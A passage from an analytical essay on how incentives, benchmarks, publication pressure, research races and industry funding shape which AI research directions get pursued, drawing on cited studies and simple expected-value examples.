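Rewarding only the current best score removes the attraction of less crowded approaches. Suppose approach A scores 90% on a benchmark, approach B scores 70%, and good conferences require a new record. A researcher who raises A to 90.5% gets a paper accepted, while one who raises B to 80% does not, despite gaining twenty times as many points. However crowded A becomes, moving to B offers no chance of a record by the next deadline. Someone who can wait until B overtakes A still has a reason to move, because the reward may be enormous, as it was for AlexNet's creators, but few doctoral students can wait that long.

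Even credit for being first may attract fewer people to B than the example suggests. Stein (2021) compares winners and losers of real scientific races and finds that scooped teams receive only 20% fewer citations. If A succeeded and its seven losers each got 80% of the winner's credit, the average on A would be 0.825 of a prize. With A's 0.55 chance of success, each person could expect about 0.45 of a prize, compared with 0.18 on B, so nobody would want to move. This overstates the expected credit on A, because a researcher who was far behind would get less than a close runner-up. Still, the more credit a field gives runners-up, the less reason anyone has to leave a crowded method.

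Rewarding whoever is first has other drawbacks. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that Kitcher and Strevens rely on strong assumptions about whether findings replicate, and that the rule discourages researchers from checking whether they do. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, add that how news spreads through a community affects who gets the credit, which can disadvantage some researchers.

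Ambition also fails to draw researchers to a method that needs many people before it produces anything. Suppose a hundred researchers all work on method A, which has a 60% chance of success, while method B would have a 30% chance with twenty people but almost none with one. Each researcher on A has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. On the S-shaped curve that Kitcher uses for such cases, someone who moved to B alone would have about a 0.2% chance, so nobody moves. If ten people moved together, each would have a 1.5% chance. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors who can move a whole group at once may solve this problem.

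The researchers in Kitcher's model all know each method's chance of success, which is unrealistic for exploratory work. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) instead simulates researchers exploring an unknown landscape, in which each point is an approach and its height is the approach's value. It finds that a mixture of mavericks, who avoid what others have tried, and followers is ideal in many research domains, because the mavericks stimulate the followers to produce more.

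Kitcher's researchers also agree on what counts as a solution. De Langhe and Greiff (2010), in *Standards and the distribution of cognitive labour*, drop this assumption and let approaches with different standards compete for members. Each researcher joins the approach with the highest value of:

personal preference + c × the approach's share of recent output

Here c is how much a researcher gains from joining a large approach. A researcher might rate interpretability at 0.7 and benchmark-driven engineering at 0.3, in a field where engineering produces 80% of the output and interpretability 20%. Each approach's score is its rating plus c times its share of the output. Interpretability scores higher when c is 0.5, at 0.8 to 0.7, but engineering scores higher when c is 1, at 1.1 to 0.9.

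De Langhe and Greiff simulated 1,000 researchers choosing among five approaches. When c was 1 or more, everyone settled permanently on one approach, and small differences at the start determined which one. When c was lower, the leading approach eventually lost its lead as new researchers replaced those who died. The model includes no measure of how good an approach is, so it can show how a field gets stuck with one approach but not whether that is a mistake.

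### Whether researchers should know less about each other's results

With a public leaderboard, everyone learns at once which method is winning. Kevin Zollman's simulations in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) suggest this can do harm. Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and a new one 55%. In ten trials, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times. If everyone sees such a result, they may all abandon the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a community with fewer connections, some researchers don't see the result and keep testing. Zollman found that such communities can be more reliable, although they take longer to agree.

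This result is weaker evidence than Lotfi and colleagues suggest when they cite it as confirmation from formal models. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the advantage of fewer connections depends on the values chosen for the model's parameters. In the example, for instance, with 1,000 trials instead of ten, the chance that the new method falls below 50% is less than one in a thousand, so a sparse network has hardly any bad luck to protect against. Zollman (2025) now writes that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

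The model also doesn't fit the history of neural networks very well. It assumes that each method has a fixed success rate, which researchers may misjudge. The disappointing results around 2000 were probably a fair measure of the networks people could build at the time, but the method later became much better because of faster hardware and more data. Hiding other groups' results might have kept more people working on neural networks, but Zollman's simulations can't show whether that would have helped.

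### The success of benchmark-driven research

Koch and Peterson's history supports a serious objection to this argument. They conclude that AI made its most dramatic progress after its researchers stopped setting their own agenda, and largely because they stopped. They suggest that the market for automated customer service did more than any theory of the mind to produce machines that can hold a conversation.

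Lotfi and colleagues reply that benchmarks rewarded ideas that came from earlier exploratory research. They argue that a neural network could win the ImageNet contest in 2012 only because a few researchers had kept working on such networks through decades when they were out of favour. This is right about AlexNet, the winning network, which closely resembled one from 1989. But new ideas have also emerged during the benchmark era. Researchers at Google showed in 2013 that a network could learn from unlabelled text by predicting words, and introduced the transformer in 2017.

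Koch and Peterson see essentially no major innovation in network design between 2017 and 2021, which fits the harvesting account better. But four years is a short time, and it makes sense to stop looking for new designs while the current one keeps improving. Chollet told them that the field would explore again when progress with its current approach stalled. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test based on his own definition of intelligence, show no sign of such a stall.

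Lotfi and colleagues also reply that success at building capable systems is no evidence that researchers will succeed at making them safe. This argument is most convincing where people still disagree about what counts as safe.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that a field must let its researchers explore freely in order to advance. It doesn't show that AI would have advanced more slowly if, say, a fifth of its researchers had worked on unpopular methods. Benchmarks weren't the only cause of the progress, and Koch and Peterson themselves say that we can't answer whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge.

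### Failed ideas and discoveries that nobody made

Every neglected idea that Lotfi and colleagues describe eventually succeeded. Suppose that researchers set aside 1,000 ideas in 1997 and that five of them later became important. Histories of AI would describe the five, but a funder in 1997 would have had no way to pick them out of the 1,000. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish such ideas from deservedly ignored ones in advance, and that some of the work they want to protect will fail. They don't give the share of neglected ideas that turn out to matter, which a funder needs to know.

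People who defend benchmarks by pointing to AlphaFold and GPT-4 also pick only successes, leaving out the record-setting papers that nobody uses any more. A fair comparison would take every paper from a given year and count how many with good scores and how many with poor scores mattered later. The closest evidence that Lotfi and colleagues cite is a study of 65 million papers and patents, in which small teams more often disrupted existing lines of research and large teams more often developed them. The study isn't limited to successes, but it compares team sizes rather than benchmark scores.

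Discoveries that nobody made are even harder to count. If an idea was abandoned because of benchmarks before anyone noticed its value, no record of the loss exists, so critics can call the claim that discoveries were lost unfalsifiable. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't name a lost discovery. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect biodiversity without knowing which species will prove essential. They add that the narrowing of research can be observed even if the resulting losses can't, and cite a finding that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing.

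But a field also narrows when it discards bad ideas, so narrowing isn't a loss in itself. Lotfi and colleagues say that under real uncertainty, less diversity harms a field in expectation. In the example with ten researchers, that is true only if B's chance is above 0.11, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real neglected method. Their stronger argument is that if they are wrong, the field loses only some efficiency. Moving two of the ten researchers lowers A's chance by five percentage points, which is a small loss to accept as insurance, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify moving six.

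The comparison with conservation also overstates the danger in one respect, because people often rediscover a good idea, while an extinct species doesn't come back. Ideas related to backpropagation appeared in control theory in 1960, before the Finnish thesis and Werbos's work on neural networks. A field that neglects an idea usually loses time. For translation software, a ten-year delay means ten years of worse translations. For safety research, the same delay could be as bad as losing the idea for good, if developers build a system they can't control before anyone finds the method they needed.

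## How the pace of research affects what gets studied

A researcher who wants to spend five years on a neglected idea has to get by with few papers during that time and risks someone else publishing the result first. In AI research, the systems may also change so much by then that the result no longer matters. These pressures have different causes, so a general call to slow down would relieve some more than others.

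### What slow science asks for

In 2010, anonymous researchers in Berlin published a one-page manifesto under the name Slow Science Academy. Laborjournal, a German science magazine, reported that they wanted to slow research down to make it more careful and to reduce errors and misconduct. They accepted journals, impact measures and publicity as part of modern science, but insisted that science had to involve more than these. The Slow Science Academy (2010) asked for time to think, to digest and even to misunderstand each other. It also refused to keep explaining what its members' work would be good for, "because we simply don't know yet". According to Worldcrunch's *You've Heard of Slow Food*, supporters mainly object to the pressure to publish as many studies as possible.

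*The Slow Science Movement Must Be Crushed*, published in Scientific American, agrees that scientists rush results into print, exaggerate and cut corners, but opposes the movement. That position is consistent, because the remedy for careless work might be better checking rather than slower research. Whether speed itself does harm depends on what is happening quickly: the publication of papers, rivals' work on the same question, or changes in the technology under study.

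### More papers than anyone can read

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences because journals take longer. The Lamarr Institute's *Slow Science* (2021) describes exponential growth in NeurIPS submissions between 2014 and 2019, and puts the usual gap between major deadlines at about two months. A researcher whose project produces nothing publishable for a year therefore misses about six chances to submit. Authors also resubmit rejected papers to the next conference, hoping for better luck with reviewers, which adds to the reviewers' load. In 2020, Yoshua Bengio proposed that conferences present fewer papers, each developed over a longer period, and leave most publishing to journals.

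In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that too many papers can hold science back. The rate at which scientists publish rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor collect, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox.

Their main explanation is that a scientist's attention is limited. Suppose someone can read 250 papers a year. In a field that publishes 1,000, they can read a quarter of them, and an unusual idea from an unknown author has a fair chance of finding readers. In a field that publishes 10,000, they can read only one in forty, so most people fall back on papers that are already well cited. Authors who know this have a reason to stay close to familiar work. Universities add to the problem by counting papers when they hire and promote, because papers are easier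 to count than progress.

Some evidence suggests that scientific progress has slowed. Researchers who compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though science had far more people and money by then. In 1970, 90% of Nobel-winning discoveries were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. This could also mean that prize committees now take longer to recognise a breakthrough. Another measure, based on citations, doesn't count AlphaFold as disruptive. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these weaknesses, and are more confident that progress per paper has fallen than that total progress has slowed.

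Showing that the large number of papers caused the slowdown is harder. If the remaining problems were simply more difficult, each advance would also take more people and papers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that tools improve and new fields keep opening, but these changes may offset only part of the added difficulty.

They also write that progress in AI itself seems mostly flat, although some researchers are listed as authors on nearly 100 papers a year. This claim has held up poorly for AI's capabilities, since scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems rose steeply after the essay appeared in July 2025. It is more plausible for our understanding of AI, given ARC's difficulty in explaining a model with 432 parameters.

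### Scientists who use AI

AI tools let scientists produce papers faster, so their effect on other sciences gives some idea of how working faster affects what scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature accepted, covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified the papers that used AI, which made up 0.75% of the total.

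Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who didn't, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it could expect to lead their first project after 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for the others.

The researchers measured the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on related subjects lie close together. They then calculated the diameter of the region that a batch of papers covers. This diameter was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other, so they were linked mainly through the popular result they all cited. AI work was concentrated on topics with plentiful data, and a topic's funding priority had almost no relation to how much AI work it attracted. Questions about the origins of natural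 phenomena, for which data is often scarce, may therefore get less attention.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers less ground than it used to. Adding narrow papers to a literature can't shrink its range. The range shrinks only if scientists who take up AI abandon other subjects. The career rewards make that plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

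Hao and colleagues also say that they can't fully establish cause and effect, though AI users still had an advantage over non-users with similar early careers. The study excluded computer science, so its results apply to AI research only by analogy.

The pressure to produce quickly is strongest for people without a permanent job. In Upstream's *Research Fast and Slow, in the Age of AI*, Min-Yen Kan asks whether a senior scholar could in good conscience tell a student to work on a problem that has no open dataset, metric or leaderboard. Kan deliberately argues one side to start a debate, and offers no data. He also says that students now post early drafts online to claim an idea first, which makes his question harder to answer.

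### Racing a rival

The best evidence on how such races affect research comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by growing crystals and fitting a model to experimental data. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail in the data is.

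In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether competition lowers quality. They predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only facts that researchers knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams than those at the 10th. Researchers also finished them two and a half months sooner, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

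Difficulty seems to explain only part of why structures of more promising proteins are lower in quality. Controlling for protein size, a sign of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only 10%. A better check came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures. These groups have less reason to race, and they publish journal articles on only 19% of their structures, while other researchers publish on 83%. Difficulty alone should lower quality equally for both kinds of team as proteins become more promising, but quality fell 0.4 standard deviations further for the teams that compete. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 34th percentile.

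Hill and Stein prefer this estimate and consider it conservative, because the genomics groups may race a little too. They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined working on a project, some with a rival almost certainly working on it too and the rest with almost certainly none. Those with a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but scored only 3.4% lower on an index of planned quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, or most of the harm may come from working faster rather than from skipping steps.

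The penalty for losing a race is smaller than this behaviour suggests, because scooped teams still receive most of the citations that winners do. But they are less likely to publish in a top journal, as Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025).

Hill and Stein expect similar effects in fields where researchers agree on which projects are promising, lose something by coming second, and can improve their work by taking more time. A public leaderboard almost automatically meets the first two conditions, because everyone can see the target and a method that would have set a record last month may not set one today. The third is less certain, because some advances in machine learning depend on a lucky guess that an extra six months wouldn't improve.

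If machine learning behaves like structural biology, racing affects the choice of subject as well as the quality of the work. For the least promising proteins, competing teams and genomics groups did work of about equal quality. A careful researcher can therefore avoid the rush by choosing a question that few others care about. That helps divide effort between methods, but it leaves the most important questions to researchers who are rushing.

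### When speed exposes mistakes

A rushed result does little damage if others can easily improve it. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who in 1960 published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species. If he had feared a rival and published a year earlier with 350 species, someone else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

With proteins, however, a team that wants to improve on a rushed structure usually has to grow new crystals and start over. If the first team spent six months on a blurred structure and a careful job takes a year, the field spends 18 months on work that could have taken 12. Later teams did recover about three-quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that the repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

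Machine learning is closer to the bird survey when researchers share their code and data, because other groups can then quickly rerun the experiments, as Donoho describes, and correct any mistakes. Publishing early may then be better than waiting to check the work more carefully, because many people will look for errors that the first team might never have noticed.

This advantage disappears when a result depends on a training run that costs millions of dollars, because a second team would have to pay to repeat the whole run. It also disappears when the details are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that asked researchers for the code and data behind 204 papers in Science, and only 44% responded. Companies that keep their methods secret prevent this kind of checking.

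Fast comparison is also better at finding wrong scores than bad tests. A rerun will reveal that a reported score is wrong, but everyone who reruns a bad test will get the same misleading number. Even a known error may change little, as when Humanity's Last Exam remained popular after errors were found in it.

Researchers may also choose a project because it gives quick feedback. *State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) recounts Liberman's story that speech researchers who had resented being ranked by funders soon began to test every new version of their systems themselves. Liberman compared this to gambling and called the cycle of training and testing "addictive". Campolo suggests that benchmarks tie research to the current record, because researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one of the same kind. This is a hypothesis in a short commentary, and the history of the transformer shows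 that a field full of benchmarks can still produce a new design. If the hypothesis is right, it would help explain why a researcher might prefer a question they can answer tonight to one that would take three years.

### Research that may arrive too late

A researcher has to consider how long the subject will stay the same, even with no rivals and no pressure to publish. A study of one model's weaknesses loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model. A general theory of how networks learn should last longer, but it takes longer to develop.

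Suppose a team can choose between a ten-year programme and a two-year project. The programme has a 0.3 chance of success, and a success would be worth 1. The project has a 0.5 chance of success and would be worth 0.2. The team also thinks that its result has a 0.4 chance of still being relevant in ten years and a 0.95 chance in two. The expected values are:

ten-year programme: 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.12

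two-year project: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095

The programme is the better choice. But suppose the team comes to expect faster change, and lowers the chance of staying relevant to 0.2 for the programme and 0.85 for the project. The programme is then worth 0.06 and the project 0.085, so the project becomes the better choice. With these values and chances of success, the programme is better whenever its chance of staying relevant is more than a third of the project's.

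Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends that a team unsure which forecast is right consider how likely each timeline is and how much a strategy would achieve within it. In the example, the two options are equal if both forecasts are equally likely. A team that gives the faster forecast a 40% chance should choose the programme, by 0.096 to 0.091.

The comparison understates the value of short projects, because a team that finishes a two-year project can start another. Suppose it completes five in a row, each with the same chance of success and the same value, and that on the slower forecast the chance of relevance falls from 0.95 for the first to 0.85, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.4 for the others. Together they are worth 0.345, almost three times as much as the programme. The case for the programme then depends on it producing something that a series of short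 projects can't, such as a theory that makes sense only as a whole.

The choice between long-term and short-term work is more urgent in safety research, because an explanation of how models work is most useful before developers build systems that would be dangerous to run without one. If interpretability researchers expect those systems to arrive before they can complete an explanation, they have a reason to work instead on tools they can use next year.

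Vladimir_Nesov (2025) disagrees in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, arguing that AI systems may soon be able to do research themselves and that people could then hand them unfinished work. On this view, even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda has value, because it could direct those systems towards work they might otherwise neglect. The judgement of people working now would also help the systems turn early theory into practical methods.

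His argument can change the result of the calculation. On the faster forecast, there is a 0.8 chance that events overtake the ten-year programme. If its unfinished work would then be worth 0.05 to AI researchers, this adds 0.04 to the programme's value, bringing it to 0.10, which is more than the project's 0.085. But the 0.05 should include only what the AI researchers couldn't easily have worked out for themselves, which nobody has measured.

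Commenters on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* disagreed. One sided with Nesov and added that people undervalue long-term work because they treat their most likely timeline as if it were certain. Another thought short timelines probably make such work ten times less useful, which would lower the programme's value from 0.12 to 0.012, far too little to compete with the short project. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that preparing work for AI agents to finish calls for somewhat different priorities than preparing to finish it oneself. Presumably a clear statement of the problem matters more, and practical skill that exists only in a researcher's head matters less.

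Researchers also have a reason to postpone some work when their tools are improving. *You should delay engineering heavy research* compares this to space travel, where a probe launched later may overtake an earlier one because it has a better engine. If a study would take three years with today's tools but one year with the tools available in 18 months, a team that waits will finish six months sooner. The advice applies to engineering, so while it waits, the team could do the thinking that the tools can't yet do.

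### What AI agents make cheaper

Handing work over and waiting for better tools both depend on what AI agents can do. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested this with a method it calls shadow evaluation. Agents received the central questions of two good, unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, so they couldn't look up the answers, and each paper's authors graded their work. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

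Two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question one way may undervalue a different approach. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which agents greatly reduced alignment failures when they received a score after each attempt. The tasks differed in other ways, so the score may not explain the whole contrast. But an agent that can check its progress automatically can try many ideas and keep the best, whereas on an open question it first has to decide what would count as progress.

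This could shift research towards questions that can be scored, even if nobody's interests change. Suppose a benchmark project and an exploratory project each take six months, and that engineering accounts for 80% of the first and 40% of the second. If agents take over all the engineering, the benchmark project takes 1.2 months of a person's time and the exploratory one 3.6. A researcher could then finish three benchmark projects in the time one exploratory project takes, where before they could finish only one. A department that counts papers would notice the difference, but one that wanted exploratory work could use the saved time for it, as Kan recommends.

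Benchmarks may also determine which sciences get the most capable AI assistants. *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) argues that when scientists contribute problems to a public test, developers improve their models more in the areas it covers than in others. If chemists write hard tests and geologists don't, chemists may get better assistants, do more research with them and write more tests. Spelda and Stritecky therefore want reviewers of such problems to consider which areas a test will lead developers to improve, as well as whether the test is valid. They suggest favouring tests on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing tests. That would keep the set of tests varied, but a score can also be unpredictable because a test is noisy or badly designed, so reviewers would still have to check validity first.

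Fast solutions can also drive people out of a subject. Narayanan and Kapoor retell the mathematician William Thurston's account of his early work on foliations, a branch of geometry. He proved so many of the main theorems that others began advising students to stay away, and the field emptied within a few years. Thurston believed plenty of interesting, approachable questions remained. But his proofs were hard to follow, and mathematicians earned credit for proving theorems rather than for understanding those he had already proved. An AI system that solved a field's best-known problems could have the same effect, unless researchers also earned credit for working out why the solutions are right.

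## Commercial pressure and openness

Most AI researchers now work for companies, so companies largely decide who gets several years to work on an open question. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked published papers to US Census employment records to follow 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

Industry's share of AI papers rose much less over roughly the same period, from 27% to 32%, while its share of AI patents rose from 86% to 95%. Companies employ about two-thirds of these researchers but take part in only a third of the papers. The rest of their researchers' work may be product engineering or research that outsiders never see.

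### How company money can affect the choice of research

A company can influence what researchers study without directing them. A university researcher who can't afford to train a large model has to study smaller ones or find a company to work with. A team with a product to release in six months has little use for a result that will take three years. A record score is also usually more useful for advertising than a better explanation of an old model.

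High pay can influence people who haven't yet joined a company. Akcigit and colleagues report that the best-paid 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 in 2001 and $392,000 in 2021.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, which has not been peer reviewed, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to a leading AI conference between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee scores and job histories. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Among students, this effect applied to men, while women whose papers were accepted were more likely to get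 tenure-track university jobs instead.

A student who wants a job at one of these firms therefore has a reason to choose a topic that such a conference will accept. The comparison doesn't test whether students do choose topics this way.

Companies also have an economic reason to neglect some research. Suppose one project would earn a company $3 million and benefit nobody else. Another would be worth $20 million to the world, but the company would receive only $2 million of that. Even managers who aren't short-sighted will choose the first project, although the second is worth nearly seven times as much. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) applies this reasoning to the variety of research. Everyone benefits if somebody continues work on an alternative to deep learning, but whoever pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit.

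Lotfi and colleagues contrast AI with the internet, GPS and semiconductors. Governments and universities paid for most of the early work on those technologies, whereas venture capital and large technology companies now drive AI, and these favour research that can soon make money. This generalisation is plausible, but it needs evidence about what companies study.

### Who has the computers and the leading models

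MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* introduces a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who argue that industry increasingly dominates computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. They found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. In image classification, industry's models were on average 29 times larger than universities' models in 2021. Demand for graphics cards on Canada's national research computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only a fifth of that demand.

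Industry's lead in resources also shows up in results. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson report that its share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Across 20 benchmarks, they found that companies, alone or with universities, held the record 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020. Companies therefore had a part in most of the records even before the transformer.

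Estimates of industry's presence at AI conferences depend on how it is defined. By 2020, 38% of papers at leading conferences had at least one industry co-author, up from 22% in 2000. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead counted papers that acknowledge company funding. Among 49,811 papers from ten conferences, the share was 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound because they probably miss many papers by company employees, who have little reason to acknowledge their employer as a funder. The share may have fallen after 2020 because companies funded less research, or because they published more of it on their own websites.

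### Whether company research is narrower

Klinger and colleagues compared the range of topics in company and university research. They collected AI papers from a large online archive of preprints, papers that researchers post before or without peer review. A program grouped the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics. One of their three measures of diversity multiplies the shares of two topics by the distance between them, then adds up the results for all pairs:

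diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of research on topics i and j, and the distance dᵢⱼ is larger when the two topics rarely appear in the same paper. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. If each takes up half of the research, diversity is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If one grows to 90%, diversity falls to 0.072. If the two remain equal but are closely related, at a distance of 0.2, diversity is 0.05.

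Klinger and colleagues compared papers from after 2015 that involved companies with those that didn't, drawing 30 random samples of 1,000 papers from each group. Company research was less diverse by all three measures. Companies wrote relatively often about advertising, recommendation systems and faster computing on graphics cards, while universities wrote more about medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

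The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues also studied 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each, adjusting for how much each one published between 2018 and 2020. In the simplest version of this analysis, companies were narrower in eight of nine comparisons using different forms of the three measures, but only two of the differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Perhaps a typical company covers nearly as many topics as a university with the same output, but companies choose the same topics as each other. That would make them narrow as a group without making each one very narrow.

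Stanford, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, although the estimates for single organisations are very uncertain. These universities often work with companies, so company influence could explain their narrowness. It is equally possible that the universities and companies hire from the same small group of people, who already agree about what is worth studying.

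Companies can also influence topics through the attention their papers receive. Among the preprints, papers involving a company averaged 26.5 citations, compared with 13.6 for the others. The ratio was still about two to one after Klinger and colleagues adjusted for year, topic and number of institutions. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cited newer work than unfunded papers did, and increasingly cited each other. Their references are unlikely to lead a researcher to an abandoned idea from the 1990s. But papers in fast-moving subfields cite recent work regardless of who funds them.

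Klinger and colleagues call their study descriptive and don't claim that companies caused the narrowing. Deep learning may have attracted both company money and university researchers because it worked. They also accept that some variety may have little value, for instance if researchers keep using an old method because they haven't learned a better one.

### What changes when a researcher moves

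Following the same researchers before and after they move to industry gives better evidence of cause, because it removes lasting differences between those who move and those who stay in academia. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move. Three years after it, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers a year than the comparison suggests they would have had they stayed in academia. They also had more than six times as many patents, though from a low starting point.

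This is fairly strong evidence that moving to a company reduces publication. It isn't conclusive, because some researchers may move because they have already decided to stop writing papers and build products. Research done at companies may also become public through patents. An inventor has to describe an invention publicly to get a patent, so other people can learn from it even if they can't freely use it.

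Miserocchi and colleagues have some evidence that the published work of researchers who join large firms shifts toward AI. They compared people who joined one of the six large firms with people who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the firms published about 46% fewer AI papers and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science. Someone who would have written ten of each would write 5.4 AI papers and 3.5 others, so AI would rise from half of their published work to about 60%. The researchers estimate that such moves reduce the number of papers published each year by about 1,050 in AI and 1,978 in other areas of computer science. This estimate may be too high, since people who hope to join a firm may publish unusually often just before they go.

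The effect of moving to industry on the quality of research is less clear. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) reports that researchers' work tends to become less novel and have less impact after they move. In *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021) found that researchers gained citations, but that the gain faded the longer they stayed in industry. But Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who moved to the six firms produced more AI papers among the most cited 10%. These results may all be correct, because the studies define industry and impact differently.

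None of these studies covers researchers' unpublished work. A company scientist might spend five years on a radical idea without any of that work appearing in a publication database. Universities also lose some of the people most likely to have set their direction. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a model based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

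### Long-horizon research inside companies

Companies do sometimes pay for research with no clear product. Google researchers introduced the transformer, basic research that companies could also use almost immediately. Much of the interpretability research described earlier came from teams at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, even though nobody knew whether explaining a model's internal features would be useful. Companies also gave university researchers free software such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, along with some trained models that few universities could have afforded to build.

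Companies have had commercial reasons to publish their research. Klinger and colleagues mention that publishing attracts talented staff, and that a published method may be most valuable to a company that already has the data and machines to use it. They also suggest that large technology companies could share ideas at little risk because they operated in neighbouring markets and didn't compete much. That last reason is weaker when these companies sell rival AI assistants.

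Google DeepMind's disappointing experiments with sparse autoencoders are enough to explain why it turned away from them, without assuming that the company lost patience with slow research. A company ending a project that was doing well by scientific standards because it wouldn't help a product in time would be better evidence of commercial pressure.

Some researchers hold a university post and a company job at the same time. Fortune (2025) reports that several leading laboratories allowed this before ChatGPT, and that academics disagree about whether it has become less common. Akcigit and colleagues found that outside jobs provided a growing share of AI academics' income after 2017, but their data stop in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. A joint post can protect slow work if the university pays for it and the company supplies the computers, but it can also give the company influence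 over the academic's students.

A new company could instead promise its researchers that they won't have to build products for several years. How long it can keep the promise depends on its costs. If it raises $1 billion and spends $200 million a year, the money lasts five years. If it starts at $200 million but has to double its spending every year to keep up with other laboratories, the money runs out halfway through the third year. A research programme that needs little computing is therefore much easier to protect than one that has to train the largest models.

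### What openness includes

A company can publish a paper about a model and still keep everything else private. Different measures of progress require different kinds of openness:

| What researchers share | What outsiders can do with it | Measures that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Judge the reasoning and build on it | New ideas, predictions made before a run |
| Code | Repeat the method and count its operations | Reproducibility, efficiency |
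| Training data | Check what a model had already seen | Generality, efficiency in the use of data |
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Examine the model's internal activity | Understanding |
| Failed results | See how many attempts a success took | Reproducibility, total cost |

Leaderboards require little of this, because someone can rank ten secret models just by sending each the same questions. Secrecy therefore strengthens the position of benchmark scores. Capability is the easiest thing to measure from outside, so even people who would rather measure something else focus on it.

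Access to weights matters most for interpretability. Wang and colleagues could trace the name circuit in GPT-2 because anyone can download the model's weights. Outsiders can still study small open models like GPT-2, but their findings may not apply to the largest private ones.

A group that has a model's weights but not its training data can examine or adapt the model, but can't reproduce the result or check how the model was made. Failed experiments are the least likely to become public, because a company gains little by documenting them and would save its rivals time if it did. University researchers also have little incentive to report failures, because they get little credit for them.

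### Measuring how much companies disclose

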